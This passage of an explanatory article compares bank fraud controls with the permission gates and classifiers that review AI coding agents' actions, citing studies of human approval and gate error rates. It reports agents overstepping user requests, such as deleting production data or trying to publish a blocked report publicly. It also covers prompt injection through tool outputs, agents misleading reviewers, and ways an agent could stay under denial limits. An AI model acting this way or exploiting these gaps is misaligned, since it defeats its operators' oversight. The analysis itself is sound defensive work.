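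Dynamic linking also can't protect a customer who sees the correct details and approves them because of a lie. A caller posing as the bank's fraud team may persuade a customer to move their savings to a "safe" account, and the customer will pass any identity check. The ECB and EBA found that manipulation of the payer accounted for 74% of the value of transfer fraud in the EEA in 2024, but only about 9% of remote card fraud. Customers bore about 85% of the losses on transfers, compared with 38% on card payments.

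### Holding a suspicious transfer

An instant bank transfer arrives within seconds, and the payer has no equivalent of a chargeback. The best time to stop a scam is therefore before the money leaves. Since October 30, 2024, UK law has given banks more time to do so. A minister said the aim was to "break the fraudster’s spell before money is sent" (quoted in EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time*).

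UK banks must normally deliver a transfer by the end of the next business day. *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, as amended, let the payer's bank delay it until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order. To do so, the bank must establish, by the normal deadline, reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. For a transfer ordered on a Monday, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to find those grounds and can then hold the money until the end of Friday, if there are no public holidays. It must also tell the customer by the end of Tuesday about the delay, the reasons for it and anything it needs from them, unless telling them would be unlawful.

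The bank can use the delay only to contact the customer or another relevant party, such as the police, and decide whether to make the payment. *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, says that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious and that a bank must release a payment as soon as it establishes that it should. The bank is liable for interest and charges that the delay causes, such as a late-payment fee, but not for wider losses such as a missed investment. The power to delay doesn't cover card payments that the payee initiates.

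It is hard to tell how well these holds work. UK firms told Frontier Economics that they now delay and freeze more payments, but did not provide comparable data on how many they hold or how many of those are genuine. One firm said it held fewer genuine payments as its controls improved. Another warned that delays are harder on businesses, which may need the money to pay staff.

Better figures exist for paper checks in France, where banks can block or delay suspicious deposits. According to the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement, banks stopped 41% of check fraud this way in 2025, worth €158 million. The figure combines blocks with delays, so the effect of delays alone is unknown.

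A hold works only if the delay does little harm and someone uses it to check the action. Railway's 48-hour grace period for deletions does little harm to most customers, but they can check a pending deletion only if they notice it or Railway alerts them.

### Limiting retries

A thief who fails a check may try again. EU rules require banks to block authentication, at least temporarily, after no more than five consecutive failures. Five different guesses at a random six-digit code have a 1-in-200,000 chance of success. The bank also must not reveal which proof was wrong, because then a thief could work on each one separately.

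Card networks also limit retries after a declined purchase. Under rules Visa revised in 2021, a merchant can retry up to 15 times in 30 days, but not at all if the response code means the issuer will never approve the purchase.

To see why retries matter, suppose a bad request has probability *m* of getting past a gate and the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

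1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*.

If *m* is 5% and attempts are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one of the original attempt and 15 retries gets through. Real attempts are seldom independent, because an identical request usually gets a similar score each time. But a thief can change the amount or the device, and an agent can reword a blocked command, so a gate should count failed attempts toward the next score, as velocity counters do.

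Limits also affect honest customers. France has restricted card payments by phone and mail, including by limiting repeated use. In 2025 the value of these payments fell by 21% but fraud on them fell by only 7%, so the fraud rate rose from 0.27% to 0.32%. Some honest customers may have switched to safer ways of paying.

### The cost of three choices

A review adds a third option to the earlier comparison between allowing and blocking. Let *R* be the price of a review and *d* the share of harm it catches. As before, *p* is the probability of fraud, *L* the loss from fraud and *C* the cost of blocking a genuine purchase. The expected costs are:

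- allow: *pL*
- block: (1 − *p*)*C*
- review: *R* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*

Reviewing beats allowing when *R* is less than *pdL*, the loss that the review prevents on average. So the lower threshold is

*p* > *R* / (*dL*).

Reviewing beats blocking when

*p* < (*C* − *R*) / (*C* + (1 − *d*)*L*).

Suppose *L* is €100, *C* is €5, *R* is €1 and *d* is 80%. The bank should review purchases with a probability of fraud between 1.25% and 16%, allow those below that range and block those above it. Without the option to review, the threshold for blocking was 4.8%.

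| Probability of fraud | Cost of allowing | Cost of blocking | Cost of reviewing | Cheapest |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1% | €1.00 | €4.95 | €1.20 | Allow |
| 5% | €5.00 | €4.75 | €2.00 | Review |
| 10% | €10.00 | €4.50 | €3.00 | Review |
| 30% | €30.00 | €3.50 | €7.00 | Block |

If a review cost more than about €3.80, no purchase would be worth reviewing. It would be cheaper to allow purchases with a risk just below 4.8% and to block those just above it.

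The formula assumes that a review never stops a genuine purchase, but challenges clearly do. If a challenge turns away a share *e* of genuine customers, its expected cost rises by (1 − *p*)*eC*. Suppose a false decline costs €20 for Paul's camera, and a challenge costs 10 cents, catches 95% of fraud and turns away 20% of genuine customers. Allowing the purchase then costs about €86 on average, blocking it €16 and challenging Paul €7.50. The challenge is still the best choice, even though lost sales account for about 40% of its cost.

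Suppose an agent's action could cause a $1,000,000 loss, a wrong block costs $50 because the agent's task fails, and a $2 review catches 90% of harmful actions. The 90% catch rate is an assumption, and the true figure for human reviewers could be much lower. With these figures, review is cheaper on average than allowing the action when the probability of harm is above about two in a million, but blocking is cheaper than review above about one in 2,000. At a probability of one in 1,000, the harm that the reviewer misses would cost $100 on average, twice the cost of a wrong block. When the possible loss is very large, an imperfect review is therefore suitable only for actions that are already unlikely to be harmful.

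### Choosing cases for a limited team

These thresholds assume that reviewers are always available. If they aren't, and every review takes equally long, the team should review the cases where review saves the most money. Often these aren't the riskiest cases. In the table, reviewing a purchase with a 5% chance of fraud saves €2.75 compared with the next-best choice, while reviewing one with a 30% chance costs €3.50 more than blocking it.

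The operator can do this as cases arrive by adding a charge for the team's scarce time to *R*. If the team has time only for cases that save at least €1.50, the operator raises *R* from €1 to €2.50, which narrows the range for review from 1.25%–16% to about 3%–10%.

The value of *d* also varies between cases and reviewers. One analyst may be good at recognizing stolen cards but poor at recognizing scams, and some cases may be as hard for every analyst as for the model. Research on learning to defer, a term David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced in 2018, accounts for this variation. The system estimates whether a person would do better on each case, rather than referring every case where the model is uncertain.

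Alves and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to fraud in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. Their system learns from past decisions how likely each analyst is to approve a fraudulent case or reject a genuine one. It then divides a batch of cases between the model and the analysts to minimize total expected cost without exceeding anyone's workload limit. It needs only one analyst's decision per training case, which matters because companies rarely pay several people to review the same case.

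In tests on bank account applications, with teams of nine simulated analysts, the system reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. Real analysts may make less predictable mistakes, especially when they are tired or hurried. A company would also need to know which past decisions were right, but it seldom finds out whether a rejected case was genuine.

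## How well people review risky actions

Many agent systems ask the user to approve doubtful actions, then run whatever the user approves. The earlier calculations for a $1,000,000 loss assumed that a human reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions, but in an experiment with more than 1,000 people, reviewers caught about 14%.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human review with auto mode, in which an AI classifier, instead of the user, judges whether Claude Code's actions are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers answered permission prompts as they worked in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the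 text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The testers added little to the classifier. They blocked only 6 commands that it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands the classifier caught but only about 5% of those it missed, so the missed commands seem to have been harder for people too.

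With a catch rate of 13.6%, review is the cheapest choice in the million-dollar example only when the probability of harm is between about 15 and 56 in a million. That range was about 2 to 480 in a million with the assumed catch rate of 90%, and it almost disappears with a catch rate of 5%.

The experiment has several limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. They also knew that they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful or led them to assume that nothing could go wrong. Anthropic was measuring its own product a week before making it the default for many users. It did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked, even though a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026)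 agreed that constant approval requests don't produce safe behavior, but pointed out that the classifier would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

These limits probably don't explain a gap of 75 percentage points. But engineers protecting their own production database might well do better than 13.6%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action the user had not explicitly requested that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Of those in auto mode, 2.4% did. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and another AI model graded the harm.

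### Approving commands but rejecting plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly every action were harmless. Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover any command in a language such as Python, so the agent can do almost anything without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

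*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds the same habit in 80 of 290 reports involving agents and files. Some users turned on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. This is approval fatigue, in which a long run of requests makes people less willing to evaluate each one. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a less visible form, in which people stay involved but keep accepting an agent's work without properly checking it.

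Yet users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People seem to pay more attention when approval requests are rare and the decision is large enough for them to have an opinion. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that the developers set limits in advance and planned jointly with agents, as well as watching them work and checking the results.

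The 39% may include safe plans, though, so it doesn't measure how often users catch risky ones. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design, and this takes little effort if the agent can simply revise it. A plan also leaves out steps that the agent hasn't thought of yet. The PocketOS agent went looking for a token only after it ran into a credential problem, so an engineer would probably have found nothing to object to in a plan for its routine task. Approving a plan can replace many smaller approvals only if a gate stops the agent when it departs from the plan.

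Reducing the number of prompts isn't enough by itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group had to approve or reject each action, another relied on automated review, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

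The group that set rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions. That rate was 20 percentage points lower than in the group asked to approve each action, and 14.5 points lower than with automated review. Participants had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

The people who approved every action therefore blocked about 60% of the overreach, far more than Anthropic's testers. These approvers saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which deserved a refusal, while Anthropic's testers might see one dangerous prompt after 50 ordinary ones. The two studies differ in many other ways, but people probably stay more alert when they often find something to refuse. A gate that sends reviewers only its most suspicious cases would reduce the number of requests and raise the share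 that deserve a refusal.

### Payments that the victim approves

Authorised push payment scams are the bank-transfer frauds mentioned earlier, in which a customer approves the correct details because of a lie. Seers reported in *Britain's banks see fraud cases spike after refund rules take effect* that UK losses rose 19% to £576.4 million in 2025. The consumer organization Which? reports 248,070 cases.

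UK banks check whether the name the payer enters matches the name on the receiving account. According to Frontier Economics, this covers about 99% of transfers through Faster Payments, the main instant payment system. The check can expose a fake invoice that contains a fraudster's account number, but not a seller who advertises goods they don't have. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* shows that losses from invoice and impersonation scams fell to record lows in 2025, while losses from purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs. UK Finance, an industry body, credits the falls to banks' spending on prevention and to public education, so the name check is at most part of the explanation.

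More warnings might not help. Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a report for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, explains that payers may already feel committed by the payment stage and want to finish quickly. If banks warn them about every payment, they may dismiss the warnings out of habit. Axiom suggests fewer warnings, aimed at risky payments, although much of its evidence comes from fields other than payments.

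Someone the fraudster hasn't deceived can be more effective. UK banks train branch staff to recognize signs of a scam and call the police, which prevented £58.8 million of losses in 2025, according to UK Finance. In one case, two customers had paid a roofing company £16,000 and returned to their branch after the company asked for another £15,000. The two roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. A staff member called the police, who arrested both roofers.

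UK rules give limited weight to a scam victim's approval of the payment. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims, up to £85,000 per claim. In the first 18 months, banks rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, according to PSR (2026).

People who review an agent's actions may rely on a false account of what they are approving, even though the agent usually isn't trying to deceive them. For example, if an agent mistakes a live folder for an old copy, its explanation will repeat the mistake.

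### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm tried to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for value. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), this created sell orders for 349 stocks worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount. The trader checked the value in only one place on the screen. Because price data was missing, the software had used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000 there, so the number looked right.

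The system then showed 711 warnings in a single pop-up, with only the first 18 lines visible. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large UK financial firms, 65 of them were hard blocks, which traders can't override, and the rest were soft blocks, which they can. The warning about the order's total size was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure, again because of the missing data. The trader overrode all the soft warnings at once without reading the whole list. A final confirmation box then gave the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

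| Control | Amount stopped | Amount remaining |
|---|---:|---:|
| Order as entered | – | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on individual stocks | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Soft warnings and final confirmation | $0 | $196 billion |
| Orders the trading system did not accept | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks stopped more than half of the order, even though the limit of $2 billion per stock was too high to be effective. Citigroup's New York desk also had a hard limit of $4 billion on the total value of an order, which would have stopped this one completely. The London desk got the same limit 11 days after the error.

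Traders had reason to treat the pop-up as routine. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a warning that pointed to a real software fault, and said traders saw that pop-up often. An internal audit that year found that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

The trader found the error 11 minutes after placing the order, by looking at a separate system that showed the desk's actual position. The trader expected a positive position of about $1.1 billion but saw a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. By the time the trader canceled the orders, the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. The trader had time to cancel only because the software was spreading the sale over the day.

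### What makes a review useful

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how the information in a prompt affects the reviewer's decision. They divided 80 unpaid volunteers among four interfaces and asked each to judge 12 proposed actions, half of which violated the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send it. The request seems harmless on its own because the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary.

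| Information shown | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time | Effect of approval on the odds of harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s | × 0.60 |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s | × 0.48 |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 s | × 0.37 |
| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24% | 86% | 33 s | × 0.28 |

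The last column is the share of harmful actions approved divided by the share of harmless actions approved. With a short description, approval reduces the odds that an action is harmful by only 40%. Ordinary users approve 97% of all prompts. If Anthropic's testers approved harmless prompts at that rate, their approval multiplied the odds of harm by about 0.89, so an action with a 1% chance of harm would still have a 0.9% chance after approval.

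Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. It is uncertain whether stating the combined effect helped further, because the adjusted 95% interval ran from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. Reviewers refused 14% of harmless actions with the best interface, compared with 8% with the short description.

Exact details help only if the reviewer can work out what they mean. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. In the Windows case, a prompt stating that the script would delete 48,218 live files would have been much harder to approve by mistake.

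That statement should come from software that checks the effect independently of the agent. Hossain and colleagues' monitor records the agent's actions and ignores its description of them. In their tests it detected 89% of violations, so a reviewer would not have been told about the other 11%. People also tend to follow the agent's view of a task. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent avoided manipulative website designs more often in 14 of 16 tasks, but they focused on the path the agent chose and noticed less of the rest of the page.

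Careful review takes time, so it is practical only when there are few requests. At 33 seconds each, reviewing all 20,000 daily actions in the earlier example would take about 183 hours a day, while reviewing 20 would take 11 minutes. People may also accept some delay. In the PSR's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), 83% of UK adults said they would accept slightly slower payments in return for security and protection from fraud. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and such changes may be rare enough to review carefully.

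An operator can also test its own reviewers by occasionally replacing the text of a prompt with a dangerous command, as Anthropic's vendor did. This puts no data at risk, unlike releasing blocked commands to see what happens. If reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted commands, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The tests might also make reviewers more alert, since they would find something to refuse more often.

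## How deployed gates decide on an agent's action

People review risky commands poorly when they get many requests, so Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second AI model handle most of those requests. Anthropic does this with auto mode in Claude Code, and OpenAI does it with Auto-review in Codex, its programming agent. Both systems check actions before they run, but they differ in which actions they check and what information they give the checking model.

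Auto mode began as a research preview for Team customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. On October 22 Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Some actions still go to the user. In the Chrome side panel, for example, Claude asks before making a purchase even when automatic approval is on, 9to5Mac reported in August. OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026, and by the end of that month it accounted for most of the company's internal use of the Codex desktop app, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026).

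### Which actions auto mode checks

Claude Code takes each proposed action through a fixed series of steps and stops at the first that applies. It starts with any rules the user or company has written to allow, deny or require approval for particular actions. It then approves file reads and most edits inside the project folder, because reads change nothing and the user can review edits through version control. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests, edits outside the project and subagent launches.

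Many users have rules that allow any Python command, which could defeat this arrangement, so Claude Code suspends such broad rules in auto mode. It keeps narrow rules, such as one that allows `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can let through a destructive option that its author didn't foresee. Operators can instead send almost all shell commands to the classifier, but then routine commands have to wait for a decision.

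By default, a fixed rule handles the most obvious disasters instead of the classifier. If Claude Code recognizes a command that would delete the whole disk or the user's home directory, the rule prevents automatic approval. Such a rule could have caught the command that erased a Mac user's files in December 2025.

### Two looks at the same action

The classifier is a language model, by default Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. In the first, the model is instructed to lean toward blocking and answers only yes or no. The action runs unless the model flags it. For a flagged action, the model receives the same text again with a different final instruction and reasons before deciding.

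Auto mode therefore blocks an action only if both stages flag it. If the first stage flags a share *f*₁ of harmless actions, and the second upholds a share *f*₂ of those flags, the false-positive rate is

*f* = *f*₁ × *f*₂.

In Anthropic's test on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, *f*₁ was 8.5% and *f* was 0.4%, so the second stage upheld only about 5% of the false alarms. But it also releases some harmful actions. If the first stage misses a share *m*₁ of them, and the second releases a share *m*₂ of those the first caught, the miss rate is

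*m* = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂.

The second stage can't recover anything that the first let through, which is why Anthropic made the first so cautious.

This design also saves time, because only about one harmless action in 12 needs the longer reasoning. If reasoning takes ten times as long as a yes-or-no answer, the average check on a harmless action takes 1.85 times as long as a yes-or-no answer, compared with 10 times if every action went straight to reasoning. The second stage can also reuse most of the first stage's computation, since their inputs are almost identical.

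Auto mode's second stage rechecks doubtful actions using the same evidence as the first, so it can correct a hasty judgment but can't detect that a folder is really a link to live files. A bank's one-time code is also a second check on doubtful cases, but it adds evidence about whether the buyer has the cardholder's phone.

### What the classifier may read

Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the agent's tool calls other than simple reads and searches. Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages and the outputs of its tools.

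The agent could mislead the classifier through its messages, for example by claiming that the user had already approved a deletion. Prompt injection, in which hostile instructions are hidden in something the agent reads, usually enters through tool outputs. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside website, and the agent follows it. The classifier never reads the file, so the file can't influence it, and sending passwords to a stranger is suspicious whatever the reason. A separate program scans tool outputs and warns the agent about any that look like an attack.

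When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and tool outputs, it did worse on cases where the agent had exceeded the user's request. The classifier missed the fewest harmful actions when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the classifier may lack a deciding fact. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. The classifier may also not know that a storage volume holds production data, because an agent would usually learn that from a tool's output.

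Anthropic has since supplied some of the missing facts from sources other than the agent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks for unsaved changes to a project before a command that would discard them, and passes the result to the classifier. Before the agent sends code to a repository, auto mode checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. An operator's hook can also attach a note for the classifier to a tool's result, which could identify a production volume.

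Subagents need extra checks because their instructions come from the main agent, so a task the user never requested can look authorized. The classifier reviews the task before the subagent starts, each action that needs a check while the subagent works, and the subagent's report at the end. It blocks any task it judges dangerous, but a suspicious report still reaches the main agent with a warning attached.

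### Rules about what the user authorized

The classifier follows rules written in ordinary English. Hard rules, such as the ban on sending private data outside the company, apply whatever the user says. Soft rules cover most destructive actions, and either a listed exception or an explicit request can override them. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, which overwrites a shared project's history, but "force-push this branch" does.

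Many of these rules depend on who created something and whether the user named it, which is often easier to establish than how much harm an action would cause. One blocks the deletion of a database or similar resource if the agent didn't create it during the session and the user didn't name it. PocketOS's agent ran in Cursor without such a gate, but a classifier applying this rule should have blocked its command even without information that the volume held production data. Another rule blocks a forced deletion if the classifier can't determine which folder the command refers to. The agent can then retry with the exact path.

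These rules offer less protection when the user asks for the wrong thing. The classifier is supposed to assess the contents of a script the agent wrote, as well as the short command that starts it. In the Windows case, though, the user wanted the old copy replaced, and the script's text wouldn't have revealed the links to live files. One check can also cover many actions. In Claude Code's Code Mode, the agent writes a program that calls its tools, and the classifier reviews the program once, not each call inside it.

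### A reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

Codex relies more on a sandbox, a set of enforced limits on what the agent's commands can reach. By default, Codex can read files, edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands, but can't use the network. When it needs to go beyond these limits, it asks for permission. Auto-review sends that request to a separate agent instead of to the user.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

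| What happened | Actions |
|---|---:|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and Codex continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Without Auto-review, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. The proportions depend on the kind of work and on how the operator sets up the sandbox. The counts also don't measure the reviewer's accuracy, since some of the 713 approved actions may have been harmful and some of the seven denied ones harmless.

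OpenAI's reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it typically receives tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. For example, it could list a folder's contents before approving a deletion, which Anthropic's classifier can't do.

That extra information gives a hostile file or a persuasive agent more chances to mislead the reviewer, so OpenAI took precautions. *Add guardian approval MVP*, a third-party copy of an early version of the code, contains an instruction to treat the whole history as untrusted evidence. Cunningham (2026), *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, describes a change that keeps the agent's justification out of the stated reason for a retry. The early version also shortened long text in the proposed action to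 about 1,000 tokens (word fragments that language models process). It marked the cut, but a harmful line in the middle of a long script could still have gone unread.

Codex's reviewer weighs an action's risk against the user's authorization. It can approve low-risk actions, and also high-risk ones if the user has authorized them clearly enough, according to OpenAI's (2026) account of its own use of Codex. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the reviewer's output listed its findings on risk and authorization separately, along with a decision and a reason.

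Whether an action by Codex is reviewed depends on where the sandbox ends. Codex can delete a project in the writable folder without any review, even if it is the only copy. A command to delete the user's home directory would normally need permission to leave the sandbox, and so would a deletion request to an outside host such as Railway.

OpenAI has kept changing the reviewer. Vaughan (2026), in *Purpose-Built Agent Models*, reports that its model name changed from "gpt-5.4" to "codex-auto-review" on April 16. The model itself may not have changed, because two weeks later Trębacz and colleagues still described the reviewer as GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to use little reasoning. Anthropic mentions a newer version of Auto-review released around the start of August, and Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists further changes to the reviewer on November 18.

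### Compared with a payment score

| | Card fraud score | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Purchases | Actions not already settled by a rule or exemption | Requests to leave the sandbox |
| Evidence | Transaction fields and computed features | User's messages, project instructions and tool calls | User's and agent's messages, tool calls and outputs |
| Main question | Does this resemble past fraud? | Did the user authorize this? | How risky is this, and did the user authorize it? |
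| Result | A number | Allow or block | Approve or deny, with a reason |

A fraud model learns from millions of purchases whose outcomes are known, while a language model can apply a written rule to a command nobody has run before. That suits agents, whose actions take many forms. But neither auto mode nor Auto-review gives the operator a threshold to adjust, which makes it harder to keep false positives under a set limit. A shop that blocks too many good customers can raise its fraud threshold from 75 to 80, whereas an operator whose gate blocks too much has to reword a rule, add a trusted destination or widen the sandbox, and then measure the effect.

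Anthropic could in principle get a score from the first stage, because a language model computes a probability for each possible answer. The probability of "yes" would rank actions by how suspicious they look, but it might not be calibrated.

A bank has to infer what a cardholder wants from past purchases, whereas an agent's user has usually stated it. A precise request is better evidence than a habit, but a vague one may be worse. Users can set limits as they go, such as "don't push", and Claude Code's auto mode enforces them until the user lifts them. However, the classifier finds these limits by rereading the conversation, so it can lose one if Claude Code condenses a long session and drops the message that set it. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that must never happen.

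Language models are much slower than fraud models, which take milliseconds. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's account of its gate gives a typical review time, but the early copy of OpenAI's code allowed up to 90 seconds per review. Delays matter less for agent actions than for card purchases because no customer is waiting at a checkout and most actions skip the review. If each of the 720 reviews in OpenAI's example took five seconds (an invented figure), they would add an hour, or about a third of a second per action when averaged over all actions.

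Each separate check by auto mode also uses tokens, because Claude Code sends part of the conversation along with the proposed action. Anthropic stopped charging for these tokens on several plans in August. In many sessions, its servers now do the check as part of the agent's ordinary model requests, so Claude Code doesn't send a separate one.

### What happens after a block

An agent usually keeps working after a block. When Claude Code refuses an action, it instructs the agent to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block, and usually names the rule involved. Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reasoning and similar instructions. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex then finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases.

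A false positive may therefore require only one extra attempt by the agent instead of an engineer's time. Under the earlier cost rule, a gate that lets the agent continue after a block can use a lower threshold because its false blocks do less harm.

The agent's next action may be worse than its first, so it needs checking too. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

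Both gates also limit repeated denials. Auto mode stops approving actions after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Codex ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews.

As with card retries, the limits matter because each attempt gives a harmful command another chance to get through. At the 5% chance per attempt in the earlier example, the command would get through 14% of the time in three attempts and 64% of the time in 20. An agent can easily avoid Codex's limit of three denials in a row, because any review that doesn't end in a denial resets the count. An agent denied once in every six requests would also stay under the limit of ten denials in 50 reviews. OpenAI separately monitors for attempts to game the reviewer.

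In automated runs, there may be nobody to ask. Claude Code originally ended such runs at the limit, but it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. The change keeps a few false positives from ending a long run, but it also gives a persistent agent more attempts.

Users can overrule some blocks. In Codex, a user can approve a single retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the action again and may still refuse it. In Claude Code, a user can clear a soft block by describing the exact action. For a hard block, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

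Both systems also block an action if the check itself fails. Claude Code denies the action when the server returns no verdict, and the early version of Auto-review did the same after a timeout or an unreadable answer. Both are stricter here than Claude Code's hooks are by default.

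## How often agent gates are wrong

Measured miss rates for auto mode alone range from about 6% to 81%, mostly because the tests counted different things as harmful and included different actions. Each rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how the test was designed.

### Tests by the companies

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates from three sets of actions. The first was the 10,000 employee tool calls mentioned earlier, which give the false-positive rate. The second was 52 real overeager actions, in which Claude tried to do something dangerous that went beyond the user's request. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or the problem was discovered afterward. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders.

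| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

By the formula in the previous section, the second stage releases about 11% of the overeager actions the first stage caught. These make up more than half of the final misses.

The false-positive rate is fairly precise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5% based on about 40 blocked calls. The miss rate is much less certain. It is based on about 9 misses among 52 overeager actions (17%), so the interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Those 52 may also be easier to catch than average, because the sample could only include actions that someone noticed. Anthropic doesn't state whether the 10,000 calls include file reads and other actions that skip the classifier. If they do, the false-positive rate for the actions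 the classifier evaluates is higher than 0.4%.

Later in 2026, Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier some of the extra facts described in the previous section, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those figures include attacks the developers had studied. On a separate set they never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The improvement therefore seems real. However, the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude does unprompted, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

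The earlier comparison of flagged sessions (2.4% with serious unrequested harm in auto mode, 6.3% with manual approval) doesn't give a miss rate either. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity, but a miss rate is a share of the harmful actions that agents proposed, and these percentages are shares of the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. If those systems flag more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, the percentages can differ even if both kinds of review are equally good.

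False positives alone could explain why about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block by the classifier, a figure Anthropic cites as evidence that auto mode is useful. At a false-positive rate of 0.4% per checked action, a session with 26 checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block.

Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's Auto-review on real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved in March 2026, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. It may have been right to deny some of the other 0.9%, since users may have approved those carelessly. The 0.9% isn't directly comparable with auto mode's 0.4%, because the two gates check different actions.

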